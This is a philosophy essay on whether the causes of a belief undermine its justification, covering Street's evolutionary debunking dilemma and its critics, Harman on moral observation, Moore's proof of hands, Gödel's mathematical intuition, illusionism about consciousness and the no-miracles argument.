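The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe answered Lewis in February 1948 at the Socratic Club, an Oxford debating society of which he was president. She was a Catholic and was not defending naturalism, but she thought his argument against it was bad because it confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. Delirium is a reason to doubt a report of snakes because we know that people with delirium often see snakes that aren't there. Events in the brain are merely non-rational, and as far as anyone knows they accompany good reasoning as much as bad. In Kahane's terms, naturalism provides only the causal premise,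 while the drinker's case meets both premises.

Anscombe argued that "Why does he believe that?" can be a request for causes or for grounds, and that an answer to one doesn't compete with an answer to the other. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. A valid argument would still be valid if a scientist gave a complete account of what happened in the speaker's brain.

Lewis accepted much of this criticism and rewrote the chapter for an edition published in 1960. He separated two uses of "because". In "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", it introduces a cause. In "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet", it introduces a ground, since staying in bed is a sign of the illness but didn't cause it. Lewis then asked how grounds can affect what people believe. If causes would have produced a belief whether or not there were good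 grounds for it, the grounds seem to have no effect. Anscombe later wrote that the new version still had much to criticize but came closer to the real depth of the problem.

The revised question is a good one, because a belief is justified only if the person holds it on the basis of her grounds, as the case of Miss Not showed. But a ground can also be a cause. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is named Owen. That memory is his reason for the belief and also largely what sustains it.

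A similar argument has been popular as a defense of free will. Ross argues in *Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* (1996) that if causes determine a person's belief in determinism, then her belief is no evidence that determinism is true, because causes can make people believe false things. This is correct, but she can defend determinism with arguments about physics or the brain, without offering her own belief as evidence. Ross thinks she couldn't assess those arguments as reasons if causes alone determined what she believed. To establish this, he would have to show that causes can't make a person respond to good reasons, but White's memory of the name Owen seems to be a case where they do.

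A naturalist still has to explain how brains became good at tracking the truth. Natural selection explains much of this for beliefs about snakes and fires, since animals that were often wrong about them left fewer descendants. It is much less obvious that natural selection explains how brains could track the truth about right and wrong.

### Street's dilemma

The American philosopher Sharon Street built the best-known debunking argument in recent ethics on this difficulty. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realism about value, which includes moral realism. A realist in her sense holds that some facts about what is good, or about what people have reason to do, do not depend on any of our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, feelings of approval and moral judgments. On this view, Hitler would still have been morally depraved even if everyone,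 after careful reflection, approved of him.

Street begins by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. All over the world, people tend to judge that they have a reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. Creatures who judged that kindness deserves punishment would probably have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them.

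In Street's account, natural selection favored simple tendencies rather than complete moral judgments. One example is feeling that a threat to one's offspring calls for protecting them. People later built their moral judgments on these tendencies, though they can reflect on a tendency and reject it. If the tendencies had been very different, the judgments would have been too. Male lions often kill cubs that aren't theirs, and Street suggests that if we had evolved like lions, men might feel that killing other men's offspring was called for. She describes the evolutionary details as speculative and asks what follows if they are roughly right.

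A realist then has to explain how selection is related to the independent moral truths. Street thinks there are only two options and that both are bad.

**If there is no relation** between natural selection and which values are correct, forming values under the influence of selection is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Since creatures could have so many different values, most of ours are probably wrong.

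A realist may answer that people can correct their values by reasoning about them. Street replies that we can test a moral judgment only against other moral judgments and ordinary facts. If natural selection distorted all our moral judgments, we are checking faulty judgments against other faulty ones.

On one account, selection tracked the moral truth: our ancestors had more descendants because they could see what they really had reason to do. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, the "adaptive link" account. According to that account, moral judgments helped our ancestors because they connected situations with useful responses, much as a reflex makes a person pull her hand away from a hot surface. Someone who judges that she should return favors will return them, and others will go on helping her whether or not the judgment is true.

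Street's adaptive link account is simpler than the tracking account, since it doesn't have to assume that there are any independent moral truths. It is also clearer. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but moral truths can't physically harm an animal, so it is hard to see how perceiving them would help it survive. Street's account also explains some things that tracking can't. For example, people tend to favor members of their own group over outsiders, and many have come to think that this is wrong. The tendency could easily have spread because it was useful, even though it isn't correct.

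Street concludes that we should reject moral realism. If moral truths depend on our attitudes, then natural selection helped to shape the truths by shaping the attitudes, and it is no surprise that the two match. Her argument goes further than Kahane's form, which concludes only that certain beliefs are unjustified. She treats that conclusion as absurd. She thinks most of our moral judgments aren't hopelessly off track, so a theory that implies they are must be false. Joyce accepts a conclusion much closer to the one Street rejects, arguing that moral beliefs are unjustified unless someone can find other grounds for them.

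Some realists hold that goodness is identical to a natural property, such as whatever makes people flourish. Natural selection might well have equipped us to detect a property like that. Street thinks the problem remains, because if we had evolved differently, we would have identified goodness with some other natural property. The realist still has to explain why we were lucky enough to pick the right one.

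The causal premise is also open to doubt. In *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Hanson (2017) distinguishes two readings of the claim that natural selection explains our moral beliefs, and argues that one is plausibly true but irrelevant to whether the beliefs are justified, while the other would be relevant but is false.

An explanation of why a group agrees may not explain why any one member holds the belief, as a case that Kahane borrows from Tim Mulgan shows. Nearly all philosophers agree that Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any pleasant experiences they like, refutes the theory that only pleasure is valuable in itself. Many undergraduates are not convinced. If few of those undergraduates become philosophers, this partly explains why philosophers agree, but not why any particular philosopher believes what she does. Learning about it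 should make her less impressed by the consensus, but it doesn't affect her own reasons.

In the undergraduate thesis *Quantification, Predication, and Epistemic Defeat*, Arjomand (2026) replies that natural selection partly explains why each individual has the moral beliefs she has and not others. This seems right about tendencies that developed gradually. A graduate school only admits or rejects people, whereas selection among a person's ancestors also affected which genes she could inherit. But Street's speculative history doesn't establish how much those genes influence any particular moral belief.

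### A third explanation

Street thought that a realist who accepts any relation between natural selection and moral truth must say that selection tracked the truth. This could mean that selection led people towards true moral beliefs, or that it did so *because* true moral beliefs helped them survive. Her scientific objections apply to the second claim, but a realist needs only the first.

A belief about the future can be reliable even though the event it predicts didn't cause it. Tomorrow's sunrise can't have caused anyone to believe today that the sun will rise. The belief is reliable because the earth's rotation caused the past sunrises that produced it and will also cause tomorrow's.

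David Enoch proposed a similar connection for morality in 2010. He assumed that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing whatever helped them survive. Many of the things they came to value were therefore good, even though they didn't perceive any moral truths and nothing moral caused their beliefs. Erik Wielenberg made the same kind of argument about rights. If every creature with certain mental abilities has rights, and nobody can believe that she has rights without those abilities, then anyone who believes that she has rights is correct.

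In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova discusses Street's answer that such replies are "trivially question-begging". Selection would have led us to believe that survival is good whether or not it is. Enoch relies on this belief to show that we can trust beliefs of its kind, which is the very point in question. Street compares this to insisting that one has won the New York Lottery without any evidence about the winning numbers.

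The objection to Enoch's argument has some force. If lions could do philosophy, one might argue that it is good for a male to kill his rivals' cubs, that selection led lions to believe this, and that lions are therefore lucky enough to have true moral beliefs. That lion would have as much reason to trust his moral beliefs as Enoch's argument gives us to trust ours.

It seems circular to defend moral beliefs with a moral belief that is itself in doubt. But Klenk argues in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* that it may be impossible to explain why *any* large class of beliefs is reliable without assuming that some of them are true. For example, someone who wonders whether her mathematical beliefs are reliable can't get far without using some mathematics. If this kind of circularity always makes a defense fail, the problem is not limited to moral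 realism.

### The problem of independent grounds

Whether Street's objection succeeds depends on what a person may take for granted when she defends a belief. Vavova separates two principles that a debunker might be using:

- **No Good:** it is irrational to keep a belief without a good reason to think that it is true.
- **Good:** it is irrational to keep a belief in the face of a good reason to think that it is mistaken.

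She compares the difference to that between presuming a defendant guilty and presuming him innocent. In both principles, a "good" reason must be independent, meaning it can't rely on the beliefs in question. Without this condition, anyone could dismiss a challenge by repeating the belief under attack.

In later work, Street appeals to a principle like No Good. She compares a woman who learned a fact about an American president at school with one who got the same belief from a hypnotist. Teachers try to pass on true beliefs about history and hypnotists generally don't, so only the first woman has a reason to think her belief is true. Street thinks natural selection is more like the hypnotist.

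Vavova objects that No Good would make it irrational to trust the senses. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we have to set aside everything we learned through the senses, including biology and the theory of evolution, we have nothing left to check them with. No Good would also make it irrational to trust induction. People expect the next tiger to eat meat because all the tigers they know of did, and the success of past inductions supports this reasoning only if we are already entitled to reason from past cases to future ones. No Good therefore leads to a general scepticism that has nothing to do with evolution or morality.

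Under Good, the debunker has to provide positive evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken. The obvious argument is that selection favors useful beliefs, that useful moral beliefs differ from true ones, and that ours are therefore probably wrong. But the debunker needs some way to know that they differ. Vavova's example is racism. Suspicion of people who look different may once have been useful, but we think it is wrong to discriminate by race, so in this case the useful belief isn't the true one. That judgment, however, relies on a moral belief. If the debunker lets us use moral beliefs, we can also use the belief that pain is bad, and many of the beliefs that selection gave us look correct. If she doesn't let us use any, morality could be about anything at all, and we can't tell whether selection led us towards it or away from it.

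A debunker can't show that our values are probably wrong just by pointing out that there are countless coherent sets of values and at most a few can be right. In a lottery, we know how many tickets there are and have reason to think each is equally likely to win, but we have no comparable reason to think each coherent set of values is equally likely to be the true one. There are also countless coherent accounts of the physical world, so if counting were enough, we could conclude without doing any science that ours is almost certainly false.

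This explains why Joyce's pills seem much more damaging than evolution. Someone who took a pill from the bowl can work out that she had a 50% chance of getting a false belief, because she knows what was in the bowl and that it didn't depend on what happened at Waterloo. We have no such information about morality. Vavova mentions Matthew Bedke's warning that "off track" is ambiguous. It can mean that a process is unreliable, or only that the explanation of the resulting beliefs doesn't involve the facts they are about. The pills are off track in both senses. Street gives a strong argument that selection is off track in the second sense, but a process can be off track in that sense and still be reliable, as the case of tomorrow's sunrise shows.

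Philosophers also disagree about the independence requirement. Vavova finds it plausible but notes that White questions it. In *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, Sinclair (2018) examines Joyce's claim that nobody has a believable account of how moral facts could explain the processes that produce moral judgments. Sinclair argues that whether such an account exists depends on what we may assume about moral truth, and that some of the assumptions that would allow one are reasonable. A debunker would have to show that these assumptions are unreasonable without making the debunking argument superfluous. For example, if she had a separate proof that nothing is good or bad, she would no longer need to mention evolution.

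Vavova seems right that evolution doesn't give us good reason to think that our moral beliefs are mostly false. But this helps the realist less than it may appear to. The philosophical lion could defend its values in the same way, so this defense isn't evidence that our own values are the right ones. We have better support for trusting our senses, even though we can't vindicate them without relying on them, because they could have failed their own tests. Sight and touch might have constantly conflicted, or biologists might have found that animals survive equally well whether or not they see what is in front of them. Enoch's test is much easier to pass, since nearly any creature that evolved to value its own survival will find that it was right to. Street's argument leaves the realist with a coincidence that she can explain only by relying on her own values. An antirealist can explain it more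 simply, which may be a reason to prefer antirealism as a theory of morality, but this doesn't show that people's moral beliefs are unjustified.

### Smaller targets

Vavova proposes a rule of thumb that the more a debunking argument tries to discredit, the weaker it is likely to be. She illustrates this with disagreements about abortion. Someone who disagrees with Anne about abortion but agrees with her about every other moral question has reason to wonder whether he is mistaken. He has much less reason to doubt himself because of Clarisse, a psychopath who disagrees with him about every moral question, since they share no moral beliefs he could use to judge which of them is wrong.

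Narrow arguments from evolution should therefore be stronger than Street's, but they are hard to keep narrow. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save five. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene suggested that evolution gave us a strong reaction against killing at close quarters, which people have always been able to do, but not against killing by pulling a lever. Peter Singer added that it can't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. They concluded that we should distrust such reactions and rely more on utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

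Singer may be right that pushing someone is morally no different from pulling a lever, but the evolutionary explanation does little to show it. A person who sees no moral difference already has a reason to doubt her reaction, while someone who sees one will deny that her reaction is a mere accident of history. Kahane also thinks the argument threatens other moral beliefs, including utilitarian ones. Utilitarians extend to everyone a concern for others that probably began as concern for relatives and companions. If its origin discredits the original concern, the extended version is suspect too. Even the belief that we have special reason to care about our own pain, which the philosopher Roger Crisp counts among the most secure in ethics, has an obvious evolutionary explanation.

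Debunking works much better when we know independently what the right answer should depend on. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented CVs bearing randomly assigned names. Applicants with names common among white Americans, such as Emily, got about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among black Americans, such as Lakisha. Employers already agree that a name has no bearing on how well someone will do a job. So a manager who learns that names have been swaying her has good reason to distrust her preference for Emily, whatever the evolutionary history of that bias. She still doesn't know whether Lakisha is the better candidate, but she can reread the CVs with the names covered.

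## Arguments that infer reality from the force of experience

Debunkers explain a belief by causes that have nothing to do with whether it is true. Realists sometimes point out instead that a claim strikes people as undeniable, and conclude that it does so because it is a fact that doesn't depend on what anybody thinks.

In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, Rorty traced this way of thinking to Plato, who he argued had modeled knowing on seeing. Someone who looks at a ripe tomato in good light can't help believing that it is red, and she needs no argument for it. On Rorty's reading, Plato thought that mathematical objects compel belief even more strongly, so that anyone who contemplates them properly cannot misjudge them. Truths about them would then be certain because of what causes people to believe them, not because of the arguments for them. Rorty described philosophers in this tradition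 as wanting to get "beyond argument to compulsion from the object known".

Plato's own *Meno* shows what is wrong with relying on compulsion. Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and asks a slave boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says they must clearly be twice as long, but that would give sixteen square feet, and he needs eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine. Socrates draws a square on the diagonal of the original, and the boy sees that this is the answer. But his first answer had seemed clear to him too. Plato apparently noticed the problem, because Socrates says that the boy doesn't have knowledge yet, and that true opinions tend to run away until someone ties them down by working out the reason for them. So Rorty's account fits this dialogue rather badly, though it may fit others better.

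Rorty argued instead that we are certain of Pythagoras's theorem because we are confident that nobody will find an objection to the premises we infer it from. This is a sensible account of why we trust a theorem. He also concluded that there is no objective truth, since people can endlessly redescribe the world, and Tartaglia argues that this undermines Rorty's own strategy. One can accept the complaint about compulsion without denying objective truth.

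The inference that Rorty objected to looks like this when someone states it in full:

1. **Report:** p strikes us as undeniable.
2. **Causal claim:** p strikes us this way because p is true, independently of us.
3. So p is true, independently of us.

If the causal claim is true, the conclusion follows, because the claim already includes it. But the causal claim itself needs support from evidence that other people can examine. People confuse origin with justification when they infer the conclusion directly from the report of the experience.

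The Müller-Lyer illusion shows why the report isn't enough. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads that point outward and the other in arrowheads that point inward. The second line looks longer, even after one measures both. Huemer's principle would give a person some justification for trusting this appearance until she measures the lines, but neither the principle nor the overwhelming authority that mystics report would explain the appearance. Measuring the lines helps to explain it by ruling out a difference in length as the cause.

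### Moore's hands

Moore (1939), in *Proof of an External World*, claimed to prove that things exist outside our minds. He held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", then the other and said "and here is another". He reasoned that hands are external things, so at least two external things existed. He thought his proof met the three conditions for a good proof: the premise differed from the conclusion, he knew the premise, and the conclusion followed from it.

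Moore compared his proof with an ordinary way of settling a disagreement. If one person doubts that a page contains three misprints, another can prove that it does by pointing to them. Moore admitted that he couldn't prove his premise, because he would have to prove that he wasn't dreaming. If someone suspected that one of his hands was artificial, that person could check by pressing it, but no such test would satisfy a philosopher who doubted everything external. Moore replied that he could know things that he couldn't prove.

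Lycan, in *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, thinks that Moore was inviting his opponents to compare how plausible various claims are, although Moore seems to have offered his certainty that he had a hand as proof, which looks like a plain case of the confusion. When the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart argued that time is unreal, Moore pointed out that in that case he hadn't eaten breakfast before lunch. One premise Lycan attributes to McTaggart is that being past or future is a property an event has on its own, rather than a relation to something else. A valid argument shows only that nobody can consistently accept all its premises and reject its conclusion. Moore found it much more plausible that he had eaten breakfast first than that all of McTaggart's premises were true, so he rejected the argument without needing to know which premise was false.

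Suppose three premises entail that Moore doesn't know he has a hand. If he gives each premise a 95% chance of being true, he has to give the conclusion at least 85%, because the chance that at least one premise is false can't be more than 15%. But if he is 99.9% sure that he knows he has a hand, he can give the conclusion only 0.1%. The chances that the premises are false must then add up to at least 99.9%, so he has to put at least one premise at 67% or lower. He has to change some of these figures to be consistent, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

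Moore's replies to Bertrand Russell suggest that he would choose between claims by what the evidence supports. Choosing whichever claim felt strongest would be an appeal to felt certainty. Russell's doubts about everyday knowledge depended on four assumptions, one of which was that nobody can know for certain anything that rests on an inductive argument. Moore answered that he felt more certain of knowing that he was holding a pencil than of any of the four, although he agreed with three of them. He added, in a passage that Lycan quotes, that he did not think it "rational" to be as certain of the four assumptions as he was of knowing about the pencil, which concerns what the evidence supports, not only how certain he felt.

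According to Lycan, Moore's evidence that he had breakfast before lunch was that he always did and that he specifically remembered doing so that day, whereas McTaggart's premise merely seemed true to McTaggart. This works well against McTaggart, but it is less clearly a good answer to a sceptic about the external world, who has already asked whether memory and perception are evidence of anything. The Canadian philosopher Barry Stroud compared Moore to an apprentice detective investigating a murder. The apprentice gets a list of everyone in the house from the victim's secretary, rules out everybody except the butler, and says he knows the butler did it. His master points out that the list may be incomplete. The apprentice can't refute this by insisting that he *knows* it was the butler.

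Lycan replies that the apprentice made a mistake anyone can recognize, since the secretary was a suspect too. Nobody has found a comparable mistake in Moore's belief about his hand. This is a good reply to Stroud's analogy, but some of the sceptic's premises are closer to ordinary thinking than McTaggart's are. Many people who have never read philosophy are somewhat inclined to agree that they can't know there is a fire in front of them unless they know they aren't dreaming.

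Lycan also claims that science can correct common sense, as when physicists found that a granite boulder is mostly empty space, but that a purely philosophical premise never can. Susanna Rinard answers in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* that scientific arguments rely on philosophical assumptions too. For example, a scientist may have to assume that the simpler of two theories is better when both fit the data. If such assumptions are credible enough to help overturn a common-sense belief, then a philosophical argument with equally credible premises could also overturn one. Rinard seems right, so one has to compare the premises in each case. Moore's belief that he has hands may still be more credible than the premises of an argument against it.

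Even if he does, his argument may not persuade anyone who needs persuading. Doulas, in *Moore's Fourth Condition*, reports that Moore distinguished two ways of begging the question in his lectures. He thought it unimportant if a premise is identical to the conclusion, but important if a person can't know the premise without first knowing the conclusion. A sceptic will say that his proof about hands begs the question in the second way, and Moore left the requirement to avoid this out of the published lecture. According to McPherson, in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, Thomas Kelly thinks such arguments give sceptics a reason to change their minds, while James Pryor thinks they can help justify our belief in the external world but are useless against a sceptic. Pryor's view looks more plausible, since a sceptic who doubts that anyone knows about hands has no reason to accept Moore's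 ranking.

On Lycan's reading, then, Moore neither makes this confusion nor infers the best explanation. Someone who wants that kind of inference can start from the constancy and coherence that Hume described, which an orderly world of lasting objects explains well.

### Gödel's axioms

The logician Kurt Gödel thought that we also have something like a perception of sets. Sets are collections, and mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics from the axioms of set theory, one of which is that two sets with exactly the same members are the same set. In a 1964 essay, Gödel argued that we have this perception because "the axioms force themselves upon us as being true", and he saw no reason to trust it less than our eyes. John Burgess points out in *Intuitions of Three Kinds in Gödel's Views on the Continuum* that this experience is Gödel's main reason in the essay for thinking we have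 a faculty of mathematical intuition.

Gödel was writing about the continuum hypothesis, Georg Cantor's conjecture that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers (all the points on a line). Cantor had proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. Gödel showed in 1938 that nobody can refute the conjecture from the standard axioms, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that nobody can prove it from them either. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent. *On a form of intrinsic optimism in Set Theory* (2025) quotes Gödel's argument that the conjecture has a right answer even if the axioms don't settle it. If the concepts of set theory are sound, he argued, they describe a "well-determined reality" in which the conjecture is either true or false, so the standard axioms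 must describe that reality incompletely.

Gödel's report is accurate for many mathematicians and at least some axioms. The causal claim is where he runs into difficulty. The American philosopher Paul Benacerraf explained why in *Mathematical Truth* (1973). He compared two sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

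The statements about cities and numbers seem to have the same form, so it is natural to say that each is true because there are at least three things of the right kind. But people know about old cities because cities affect them, through sight, maps and reports from people who have been there. Numbers and sets, if they exist, have no location and affect nothing. So the most natural account of why mathematical statements are true makes it mysterious how anyone knows them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* explains, accounts that make this knowledge easier to understand tend to explain mathematical truth poorly.

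The feeling also has simpler explanations. Anyone who denied that sets with the same members are identical would probably be using the word "set" for something else, so learning the word may be enough to make this axiom seem undeniable. Burgess asks whether such less mysterious abilities could explain the experience without a special faculty. This explanation works less well for the axiom that there is an infinite set, which doesn't seem to be part of the word's meaning. But years of successful work with infinite sets might make that axiom feel obvious too.

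The feeling has also accompanied a false belief about sets. It once seemed obvious to many logicians that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it, and Gottlob Frege relied on a principle like this when he tried to derive arithmetic from logic. In 1902 Russell wrote to him about the condition of not being a member of oneself. If there is a set of everything that meets this condition, it is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. Gödel knew about such paradoxes and thought they were hardly more troubling for mathematics than illusions of the senses are for physics. The comparison is partly fair, but physicists can explain how light makes a straight stick look bent in water, and the same explanation covers sticks that look straight and are. Gödel had no comparable account of how sets produce intuitions, true or false.

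Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023), in *Intuition and Observation*, find another difference between the two kinds of evidence. Gödel thought that axioms systematize intuitions as laws of nature systematize observations. Scientists with different theories usually agree about what they observed, but Ash and Clarke-Doane argue that mathematicians don't agree in this way about their intuitions. For example, Gödel's essay lists several consequences of the continuum hypothesis that he found implausible and took as a reason to think it false. The set theorist Donald Martin later wrote that some of his colleagues found it hard to see why these consequences were implausible. Two chemists who disagree about whether a liquid has turned blue can ask a third person to look, but nobody knows whose intuition would settle a disagreement about what is implausible.

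In *A Platonist Epistemology*, Balaguer defends platonism, the view that numbers and sets exist, by arguing that we can know about them without any contact with them. He proposes that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. Any consistent theory of sets is then true of some sets, so a mathematician can have true beliefs about them just by being consistent. This doesn't rescue Gödel's argument. If all possible sets exist, the continuum hypothesis is true of some collections of them and false of others, so there is no single reality for our intuitions to reveal. How forcefully an axiom strikes us also stops mattering, because a consistent axiom that seemed bizarre to everyone would still be true of some sets.

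Gödel himself gave a better reply. He thought we could have grounds for accepting a new axiom, even if it didn't seem obvious, if it had enough verifiable consequences, much as physicists accept a theory because of its results. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman makes the related point in *Ethics and observation* that observations indirectly support mathematics, because scientists use mathematics to explain what they observe, and an observation is evidence for whatever best explains it.

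This argument for mathematical realism survives as an inference to the best explanation. Its premise is that mathematics is needed in science, which other people can check by trying to do science without it, as some philosophers have, with mixed results. But the inference supports much less than Gödel wanted. Engineers and physicists constantly use real numbers, but no observation so far depends on whether there is a set larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers.

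### Moral intuition

Harman thought that ethics lacks even this indirect support. He imagines someone who rounds a corner, sees children pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. He compares this person with a physicist who sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton."

The physicist and the passerby both rely on what they already believe. He couldn't recognize a proton's trail without a theory of protons, and she couldn't recognize cruelty without some moral outlook. Harman says they differ in what explains their thoughts. If there was a proton, it caused the trail, the trail reflected light into the physicist's eyes, and his training led him to think of a proton. If his training alone would have made him think of one, his observation would be no evidence that a proton was there. To explain the passerby's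 thought, we need to suppose that the children really are burning a cat and that she objects to cruelty, but we don't seem to need to suppose that burning the cat is *wrong*.

Harman distinguishes two senses of "observation". The word can mean what the passerby observes, that the act is wrong, or it can mean the event of her thinking so. A moral principle may explain why the act is wrong, for example because it causes needless suffering. But the principle doesn't explain why she thought the act was wrong. The physicist's theory does explain why he had his thought, because it explains the trail he saw.

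Intuitions about particular cases can still count against a moral principle. Harman begins with the principle that one should always choose to have five people alive and one dead rather than the reverse. This seems right when a doctor can save either five accident victims or one who is more badly hurt, but plainly wrong when the doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man for his organs. Most people would give up the principle rather than accept this result. But using intuitions this way already assumes that they are a guide to what is right, and a realist also wants to know whether they are a guide to something that doesn't depend on us.

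Harman considers whether wrongness might help explain what people observe, because the children might have burned the cat *because* it was wrong. He answers that their belief that it was wrong would explain the act just as well, whether or not the belief was true. Nicholas Sturgeon, whose reply to Harman appears in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), holds that moral facts do explain what people do. One of his examples is Selim Woodworth, a naval officer in charge of rescuing a party of pioneers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. Woodworth did very little, and many of them died. The historian Bernard DeVoto concluded that Woodworth was simply no good. Sturgeon thinks DeVoto believed this because it was true, since a better man would have tried harder and given DeVoto no reason to condemn him.

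A defender of Harman can say that Woodworth's laziness and cowardice explain his conduct, and that calling them bad adds nothing to the explanation. But explanations often work at more than one level. A pan of water boils because it is hot, although one could also describe how each of its molecules moves. If being a bad man just consists in traits such as cowardice and indifference to suffering, then Woodworth's badness explains his conduct just as the heat explains the boiling. Harman accepts that moral facts might be reducible to other facts, much as facts about the average American are. He says that those facts never explain observations of a particular American, yet we have plenty of evidence for them because they depend on facts that do explain observations.

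Sturgeon's reply is therefore the realist's best one if moral facts consist in natural facts. But the realist has to show that they do, and the strength of an intuition can't show it. The passerby's reaction is good evidence that a cat is suffering, but the realist needs another argument to get from suffering to wrongness. Street would add that creatures with a different evolutionary history might have identified wrongness with something else and felt just as sure.

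Other realists reject Harman's test. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argued in *Moral Theory and Explanatory Impotence* (1988) that it threatens much more than ethics. When Harman says that it is *reasonable* to explain the physicist's thought by a proton, he relies on a standard for judging explanations. We can explain why the physicist believes in protons by saying that the physicist accepts this standard, without assuming that it is correct. So if we may believe only what helps to explain our observations, we may not believe that the standard is correct either.

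This shows that explaining observations can't be the only way to justify a claim, but it doesn't link any particular moral intuition to an independent fact. A realist who argues this way no longer infers moral facts from the force of moral experience and has to defend them by arguments within ethics.

### Consciousness

In all these cases, how things seem can differ from how they are. Realists about consciousness say that this isn't true of a toothache. If it seems to a man that his tooth hurts, he is in pain, even if a dentist finds nothing wrong with the tooth. The American philosopher John Searle said that with consciousness, the appearance is the reality. If that is right, the man's report of how things seem to him already contains the conclusion that he is in pain, and the realist doesn't need a causal claim to get from one to the other.

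Illusionists disagree. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Keith Frankish argues that phenomenal consciousness, which philosophers usually introduce as "what it is like" to smell coffee or feel a toothache, is an illusion. He accepts that people have toothaches, are distracted by them and want them to stop, but he denies that there is also a private quality of painfulness that no description of the brain could capture. On his view, introspection represents some of people's brain states in a simplified and misleading way, as if they had such a quality.

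The obvious objection is that an illusion is itself an experience, so an illusion of consciousness would be a case of consciousness. Frankish answers that "seems" has two meanings here. In the first sense, things seem painful to a man if he has an experience with the quality of painfulness. In the second, they seem painful if his brain represents him as having such an experience and disposes him to say that he has one. The illusionist needs only the second sense, and what a brain represents can be false. If Searle uses the first sense, he assumes that the disputed quality exists.

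The Australian philosopher David Chalmers is a realist, but he has done as much as anyone to sharpen the illusionist's case. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), he asks why people are so convinced that they have experiences that science can't easily explain. People express this conviction by speaking and writing, which are physical processes, so it is reasonable to expect an explanation of them in terms of brains. Chalmers sees that this suggests a debunking argument:

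1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

A realist who thinks that consciousness *is* a process in the brain can reject the first premise. If a toothache is a certain brain process, and that process makes a man say that he is in pain, then the explanation of what he says isn't independent of consciousness. This reply works the same way as identifying wrongness with needless suffering. It supports a good inference to the best explanation, from what people say about their pains to an inner state that makes them say it. But Frankish also believes in such a state. He denies that it has the special quality people attribute to it, and the inference doesn't show that it does.

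Chalmers himself thinks consciousness is something over and above any brain process, so he can't easily reply in this way. Instead, he rejects the second premise. He holds that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, so our justification for believing in them doesn't come from their being the best explanation of anything. He also argues, in Moore's style, that strong illusionism is false because it implies that nobody feels pain, and people sometimes do.

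Chalmers's argument is valid, and many people will find its first premise, that people feel pain, far more plausible than anything an illusionist could say against it. But Frankish can accept that people feel pain in the sense of being in a state that hurts them, distracts them and makes them complain, and deny that his theory implies otherwise. To rule this out, Chalmers has to mean that people have the quality Frankish thinks is illusory. The premise may still be true in that sense, but not everyone would accept it before thinking about philosophy.

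People's utter conviction that their experiences have special qualities can't settle whether they do, because Frankish's theory and Chalmers's both predict that conviction equally strongly. The realist can answer that her evidence is the pain itself, not her conviction. If she is right, she isn't confusing the origin of her belief with its justification, because she isn't inferring her pain from the way it strikes her. But she can't show this evidence to an illusionist, who will say that she would give the same answer if she were wrong.

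### The success of science

Scientific realists also argue from something that would otherwise be surprising, but they start from public facts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, scientific realism is roughly the view that well-confirmed theories are approximately true and that the things they describe, such as electrons, exist. Realists often argue that if these theories weren't approximately true, their enormous success in prediction and engineering would be a miracle. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument, and Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version in 1975.

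Atoms are a good example. In the late nineteenth century, some leading physicists doubted that atoms were real, partly because nobody could give a consistent account of them. The light that heated gases emit suggested that atoms vibrate, while measurements of how much heat gases absorb suggested that they are rigid. The French physicist Jean Perrin then studied how tiny particles jiggle in a liquid, as they should if molecules are constantly striking them. He used the results to calculate the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. By 1913 he could list more than a dozen ways of working out this number, from sources as different as the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, and they all gave answers between about 6 × 10^23 and 7.5 × 10^23. This agreement would be very hard to explain if molecules did not exist.

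The no-miracles argument doesn't use anyone's conviction as a premise. A physicist who finds atoms absurd can repeat Perrin's measurements and will get much the same figures. So realists who make the argument aren't mistaking the force of an experience for evidence, and its critics object to it on other grounds.

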